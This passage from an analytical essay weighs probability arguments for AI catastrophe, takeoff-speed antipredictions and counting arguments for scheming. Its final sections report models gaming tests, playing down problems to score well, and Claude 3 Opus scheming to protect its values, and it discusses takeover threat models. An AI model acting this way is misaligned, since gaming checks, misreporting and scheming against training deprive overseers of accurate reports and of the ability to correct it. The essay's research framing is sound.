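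After this concession, the argument depends on a single judgement rather than on the list, much as the takeoff argument depended on Kruel's shared premise. Soares's evidence for the judgement is the American response to COVID, in which the federal government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. On the other side, Carlsmith had pointed out that people cut back nuclear power after accidents, have refrained from cloning humans, and have built and used fewer nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950. A few examples on each side cannot support a figure like 90%, although Soares can fairly say that nobody has yet had to deal with a danger like this one on the first try.

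The commenter titotal noticed that Soares's model left out the premise that a rogue AI would win, which Soares had treated as nearly certain. Bensinger replied that human intelligence is a low bar. Evolution never selected brains for science, and the average person cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, surpassed 2,500 years of human thought about the game after about 72 hours of playing against itself. Bensinger granted that Go doesn't prove the same for sciences that depend on physical data.

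His reply gives good reasons to expect AI to out-think people, but defeating humanity also takes factories, laboratories and time for experiments, which is why Carlsmith made that step a separate premise. If there is a 5% chance that everything on Soares's list goes right, and a 20% chance that a misaligned AI fails to defeat humanity, the chance of ruin is 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%, rather than the 95% we get by leaving the premise out.

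A model can also combine steps and routes. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), people first have to build transformative AI, and the AI then has to take over. Doom follows if the AI is also misaligned or does not accept correction. If each of these four conditions has a 50% probability, the probability of doom is 19%. It would be 6% if all four were necessary and 94% if any one were sufficient.

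### The exchange over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for the claim in its title. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, asked the blogger what he meant by each stage of his estimate, then wrote a long reply.

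The Bulldog named five things that could each prevent disaster, and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, and a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe if someone does. That training is mainly reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers a model using people's ratings of its answers. He then gave a 70% chance that better methods work, a 60% chance that a frightening near miss leads people to shut the AI down, and a 20% chance that the AI could not defeat humanity. The chance that all five fail is therefore 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

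The Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and thought he had avoided it by conditioning each stage on the ones before. Harms answered that calling a number conditional isn't enough. By the time the Bulldog reaches "better methods", ordinary training has already failed, yet his reasons for optimism at that stage include steering the AI with reinforcement learning. Harms also thought the list left out routes to disaster, such as a gradual loss of power or one rogue system among many safe ones. (The Bulldog had counted deliberate misuse separately, at about 8%.)

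Harms objected most sharply to the Bulldog's appeal to an "outside view on each step", meaning a cautious guess that does not depend on the details. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century. Someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might think 99% is a reasonable guess for the chance of surviving that year. Making the same guess for every year gives a 63% chance of ruin over the century.

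Harms split the Bulldog's 60% for near misses into five steps: the AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, band together, win, and keep the technology banned afterwards. At 80% each, the steps multiply to about 33%. Harms was using the Bulldog's own method against him, but the result has the weakness Yudkowsky complained of, since people frightened enough to band together and win would probably also keep the ban.

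Changing the Bulldog's inputs shows which of these objections matter most.

| Change to the Bulldog's figures | Calculation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 2.6% |
| The AI is certain to win | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 1 | 3.2% |
| A shutdown has a 33% chance | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.672 × 0.8 | 4.4% |
| Better methods never work where ordinary training fails | 0.9 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 8.6% |
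| Ordinary training and better methods each have a 10% chance | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 23% |

The Bulldog and Harms disagree mainly about alignment. The Bulldog's two alignment stages together give a 91% chance that AI turns out safe, so the probability of catastrophe can't exceed 9% whatever the other stages are. Harms also pointed out that the book's thesis is conditional on someone building superintelligence, so a ban, with or without a near miss, is the outcome its authors hope for. Without the stages about never building AI and shutting it down, the Bulldog's probability of catastrophe is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky's figure, for a strong superintelligence built without a breakthrough in alignment, is about 99%. Harms would keep only two stages, whether people build it and whether it is fine if they do. That would avoid the double counting, but the second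 stage would contain nearly the whole dispute.

### The multiple-stage fallacy in reverse

Lewis had warned in 2021 that lists of routes can mislead as easily as lists of steps. People can conclude that an outcome is very likely because each of several paths to it seems not too improbable. Small overestimates of each path's probability then add up to near-certainty, just as small underestimates of each step's probability multiply down to almost nothing. Nobody can tell a 99% yearly chance of survival from a 99.9% chance by feel, but over Harms's century the first gives a 63% chance of ruin and the second gives under 10%.

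Someone could once have used the same reasoning to argue, wrongly, that image generators would never work. A model has to get hands, birds, colours and composition right, and it could fail at any of them. But a model that learns to draw one thing well has learned much of what it needs for the rest, so the chances of failure did not accumulate. The comparison is imperfect, because developers could throw away thousands of bad pictures and try again, whereas Soares expects the first serious failure with a superintelligence to be the last. That makes each failure far more harmful without making the failures independent.

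A list of what survival needs can involve all three of Yudkowsky's errors, since the items may be correlated, one may make another unnecessary, and people may give middling odds to things that are nearly sure to go right. Soares admits that the items are correlated and that good enough technical work might remove the need for a well-run team or for global coordination. He doesn't commit the error in its plain form, because he neither assigns probabilities to the separate items nor multiplies them. But if his figure of over 90% comes from a low opinion of human competence, the length of the list adds little support to it. A reader who finds the list convincing because so much could go wrong is making the mistake Yudkowsky described, but in the opposite direction.

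## Antipredictions and the choice of a starting distribution

Listing steps or routes only helps people combine probabilities they already have. Yudkowsky uses antipredictions to get a probability for something about which almost nothing is known. *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* introduces the idea with a news story about a new Australian lottery, in which a man who planned to play put his odds of winning at fifty-fifty because "either I win or I don't".

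He was using the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour one. He mistakenly applied it to "win" and "not win" instead of to the combinations of balls. If a lottery draws six balls from 45, there are 8,145,060 combinations, so the antiprediction is that he won't win, and his estimate would be about four million times too high.

LessWrong's definition of "antiprediction" has changed. The page, which Nesov created, used to define it as any confident statement that something will not happen. The current version defines it as a statement that sounds startling but stays close to a maximum-entropy prior. Its example is a process that could take anything from nanoseconds to centuries, and the antiprediction is that it won't take one to three years. The probability that it will is 2.6% if we spread probability evenly over the powers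 of ten between a nanosecond and a century, and 2% if we spread it evenly over the hundred years. An antiprediction is well supported when it remains likely under a change of scale like this.

### Aliens without a sense of humour

Yudkowsky's other examples come from television, where aliens tend to have two arms, two legs and five fingers on each hand, and to think like people. He says the claim "If we meet aliens, they won't have a sense of humor" only places aliens outside the small region of possible minds that contains humour, though it sounds like a prediction that they will lack one particular thing.

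Carl Shulman replied in the comments that useful traits will turn up in many kinds of mind, and that humans probably have a good share of them. Even rhyme, which looks like a human quirk, makes a poem easier to remember for any creature in which one word calls up others that sound similar. Useful traits also recur in biology, where octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar eyes separately. So if humans have a trait, that is some evidence that other minds have it too, and the distribution is not flat.

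Another commenter answered that there are many other ways evolution could solve the problems that humour solves, and that a solitary mind would have little use for humour. That may well be right, but it defends Yudkowsky's conclusion with a different argument, about what evolution selects for. Someone else in the thread doubted that we can learn which minds are possible from imagined dimensions such as "humorous or not", since that depends on what arrangements of atoms can do. Nobody has measured the region that contains humour, so calling it small is a judgement about how minds arise.

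### Why ignorance does not pick a distribution

Yudkowsky is right about the lottery because people know that a machine mixes the balls and gives every combination the same chance. Where no such mechanism is known, the principle of indifference gives different answers depending on how one divides the outcomes into cases.

Grünwald (2000), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, gives an example. Mr. X knows that a quantity is 1, 2 or 3, and gives each value a probability of 1/3. Mrs. Y can't tell 2 from 3, so she has two cases and gives 1 a probability of 1/2. Both have followed the rule correctly. Grünwald thinks this dependence on how the cases are divided does no harm when physical knowledge supplies a natural set of cases, as it does with the six faces of a die.

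Maximum entropy still requires someone to choose a starting distribution. Grünwald writes the entropy of a distribution P as the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) × ln(M(x)/P(x)), where M(x) is a weight that someone has to assign to each outcome beforehand. With no other information, the distribution with the highest entropy is M, scaled to add up to 1, so "close to a maximum-entropy prior" means close to the weights the speaker started with. If Mrs. Y gives her combined case a weight of 2, she gets 1/3 like Mr. X.

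Grünwald also suggests treating the maximum-entropy distribution as a betting strategy, even though it may not describe the world correctly. Suppose a gambler can bet on several outcomes at the same odds and knows nothing about their probabilities. Spreading the money evenly guarantees the same return whichever outcome occurs, and no other strategy has a better worst case. The gambler therefore has a good reason to spread the bets evenly even if the outcomes are not equally likely.

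### Less than a week or more than a century

Yudkowsky uses an antiprediction to argue that a very fast takeoff should not seem strange. A week is 10^49 Planck intervals (each about 5 × 10^-44 seconds), and he sees nothing special about the timescale on which humans live when time is plotted on an exponential scale from one Planck interval to the age of the universe. If an AI running on 2 GHz processors FOOMs at all, he says, it will probably need fewer than 10^15 sequential operations or more than 10^19, because the range between them is not very wide on that scale. He rounds these figures to less than a week or more than a century.

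At 2 GHz, a week is about 1.2 × 10^15 operations and a century is about 6 × 10^18, a difference of 3.7 powers of ten. Whether that gap is narrow depends on the wider range it is compared with and on how probability is spread across that range.

| How the probability is spread | Under a week | Between | Over a century | Under a week, if faster AIs overtake all the slow ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
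| Evenly over the logarithm of time, from the Planck time to the age of the universe | 81% | 6% | 13% | 93% |
| Evenly over the logarithm of time, from one clock cycle to the age of the universe | 56% | 14% | 30% | 80% |
| Evenly over the logarithm of time, from one day to 1,000 years | 15% | 67% | 18% | 19% |
| Evenly over plain time, from zero to 1,000 years | 0.002% | 10% | 90% | 0.02% |

The Planck scale inflates the probability of the fast outcome because 34 of its 61 powers of ten are shorter than one clock cycle. More than half the probability therefore goes to takeoffs that finish before the processor has done anything. Starting from one clock cycle removes these, but still gives appreciable probability to an AI becoming superhuman in a microsecond. Starting from a day assumes that self-improvement involves some slower work, such as training a new model or running experiments, and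 makes the middle range the most likely. The upper limit also matters, and someone has to choose it, because probability spread evenly over unlimited time cannot add up to 1.

A reader of *[SEQ RERUN] Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, a 2012 repost, pointed out that only the two-sided claim, "less than a week or more than a century", is an antiprediction. Predicting less than a week requires some evidence. The table supports this. The two-sided claim has a probability of 94% on the Planck scale and 90% on plain time, but the odds between its two halves change from six to one in favour of the fast half on the Planck scale to about 47,000 to one against it on plain time.

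Yudkowsky gets from the two-sided claim to the fast half by arguing that a faster AI would overtake one that needed a century. This is plausible, because a century gives other people plenty of time to build something better. But the faster AI could take five years and still overtake the slow one, and five years is in the range the antiprediction was supposed to rule out. The last column of the table assumes that every slow AI is overtaken by a faster one, whose takeoff time is drawn from the rest of the same distribution. This assumption helps his argument a great deal if one already expected a fast takeoff, and very little otherwise.

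A better version of the argument would rely on many attempts. If each AI had an independent 15% chance of taking off in under a week, there would be an 80% chance that at least one of ten did. But their speeds are unlikely to be independent, since they would all face the same problem. If self-improvement is slow for one AI because experiments take time or good ideas run out, it will be slow for the others too.

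Yudkowsky calls this "a pretty naive version of the timescale story" and offers it only to show how a claim that assumes very little can sound amazing. He later became stricter about what ignorance justifies. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an invented character, Humbali, treats two speculations about how the brain computes as equally plausible because nobody can rule out either. Yudkowsky answers that he knows enough about reality to find one much more likely. Different takeoff speeds need not be treated as equally plausible either, especially now that there is direct evidence, such as METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before.

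### Counting the goals an AI could have

The same reasoning has been more influential when applied to an AI's goals. Very few possible goals are good for humans, so an AI's goals will probably be bad for them unless something steers it towards good ones. This is a counting argument, an inference from "there are many more ways to get X than Y" to "X is likely". Soares's claim that most outcomes are ruin has a similar appeal.

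Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines a version of this argument about AIs that behave well during training to gain power later. A model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well in training helps it keep that goal. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, and other things equal, one should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith thought that some form of this idea lay behind most arguments for expecting scheming. He also noted that most arrangements of car parts aren't working cars, and most settings of a neural network's parameters aren't working chatbots, but engineers still build cars and training still produces chatbots. The argument could fail in the same way if training works against schemers, since that might quickly outweigh their greater number.

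Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attacked the argument with a parody, which concludes that training should almost always produce a network that overfits, meaning that it merely memorizes its training data. In practice, networks usually generalize. The parody's premise is that far more functions memorize than generalize, because a network has to learn a fairly specific function to do well on new data, while one that memorizes can do anything outside its training data.

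Their example is a network trained on 992 problems in adding four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions that assign one of these sums to each pair. About 10^430,096,561 of them get every training problem right. Only roughly one in 10^185,000,000 of those also gets more than half of the other problems right, but the network still learned to add.

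Bad networks are possible. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do perfectly on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Many of these networks were close to the good network in parameter space, but ordinary training avoided them and reached 98.5% accuracy on the test data.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, and consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal for rescuing it. Huemer would apply the principle only to the more fundamental of two variables. If X explains Y, one can assign equal probabilities to the possibilities for X, but must then derive the probabilities for Y from them. This would save the counting argument if an AI had a "goal slot", separate from the machinery for achieving goals, whose contents explained everything it did. Belrose and Pope think real networks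 are unlikely to have one, because keeping the machinery general enough for any goal is inefficient. In their view, the behaviour comes first and a "goal" is a description people give it afterwards. Carlsmith replied that people sometimes act on explicit goals, as when someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there, and that an AI might come to work the same way.

### Weighting the possibilities by what training favours

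Most defenders of counting arguments agreed the parody's conclusion was false, but thought the parody had counted the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, said one should count the programs or parameter settings that produce a function, not the functions. Suppose programs are 20 bits long. A simple function that uses 5 bits leaves 15 free, so 32,768 programs implement it. A complicated function that uses 18 bits leaves 2 free, so only 4 programs implement it. A random program is then 8,192 times as likely to implement the simple function, and on this count we should expect networks to generalize.

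Belrose's later work fits this reply. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated what fraction of parameter space behaves almost exactly like a given trained network. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they put the chance of hitting that region at random at one in 10^360,000,000. Networks that had overfitted occupied smaller regions than networks that generalized well. Scherlis and Belrose take this to support the idea that training finds good solutions largely because simple functions take up more of parameter space, though they doubt that training samples that space without any bias.

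Counting in this way explains why networks learn to add, but it doesn't show what goals they will have. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, argued that simplicity favours misaligned goals, because it takes fewer words to say "the goal is" and let chance fill in the rest than to specify "the goal is helpfulness". One critic asked what the counting added once the possible goals were weighted by simplicity. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, one can be confident that its chance of heads is close to 0.6, even though almost every possible guess about that chance is wrong.

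The critic also mentioned a video-game agent that had trained on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end. It learned to run right instead of to collect the coin, but moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix this. Out of a vast number of strange rules that fitted those episodes, the agent learned the intended one. Byrnes replies that such an agent can't scheme. A system that understands its own training could give the right answers whatever its goal was, so better training examples would not necessarily reveal that goal. This is a good reason not to infer too much from ordinary generalization, though it doesn't show that training would produce a schemer.

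In a related point about the parody, Carlsmith argued that the fact that training avoids overfitting counts against scheming only if the two have something in common that training disfavours. Suppose a town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and all you know about Bob is that he ate out. Chinese is a sensible guess. If you then learn that he went golfing last week, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, you know more about his taste in leisure but little more about where he eats.

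An online exchange in May 2026 returned to the choice of partition, using Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer depends on what "random" means. It is 1/3 if you choose the chord's two end points at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The person who raised the paradox argued that "a random goal" is just as undefined until someone describes the process that produces it.

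A defender of counting replied that friendly goals would occupy a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of goals. The critic called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and noted that very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs readily. Nobody knows how hard it is to design a training process that just as readily produces AIs that don't kill people. The defender largely accepted that training matters more than the count. He gave a random superintelligent network one chance in 10^9999 of being friendly, but still put the chance at about 50% after allowing for training. He called these figures purely illustrative.

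### What models have done since 2024

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) gives counting a smaller role. It predicts an AI's motives from how much the resulting behaviour helps a motive survive training and how likely the motive was to arise. The number of possible schemers affects only the second, where it makes scheming more likely. A preference for quick reasoning makes scheming less likely, because a schemer has to work out why good behaviour serves its plans. A commenter on the piece objected that even this use of counting is invalid unless one ties it to what neural networks tend to learn.

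A low starting probability may have little effect on the outcome. In the mathematical model of *Physics of RL*, an AI is at first very unlikely to reason about how to get reward, but this reasoning still comes to dominate if the training tasks are varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so researchers can test these arguments on real models.

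Belrose and Pope concluded in February 2024 that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously was "perhaps 0.1% or less". Most of the misbehaviour researchers have seen since then concerns reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking (taking unintended actions that score well) from reward-seeking (working out what will score well and acting on it). A model is reward-seeking but not reward-hacking if it considers faking a test result, decides that a grader would notice, and does the task properly. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely write the expected test answers into their code or play down problems to score well.

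Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for the motive behind such behaviour. They taught versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers another. Versions from later in training did what the grader wanted more often. However, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find this effect. The effect may therefore depend on how developers train a model.

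A reward-seeker wants the score itself, while a schemer wants something the score will help it get later. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, interviewed in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, thinks today's incidents mostly come from reward-seeking, but warns that a model with a real long-term goal could behave exactly the same way. Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always help distinguish the two. OpenAI reports that after reinforcement learning focused on capabilities, some models reasoned so elaborately about tests and training that researchers could not tell whether a model thought it was being evaluated.

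*The behavioral selection model* describes Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as scheming, though rarely, to protect its values of animal welfare and harmlessness. An estimate of 0.1% now looks too low if it covers occasional scheming of this kind, and is easier to defend if it covers only a lasting plan to take power. But this evidence doesn't support the original counting argument either. A goal drawn at random from all possible long-term goals would probably have nothing to do with the AI's training. The goals researchers have seen (high scores, animal welfare and harmlessness) are either what training rewards or close to what developers tried to teach.
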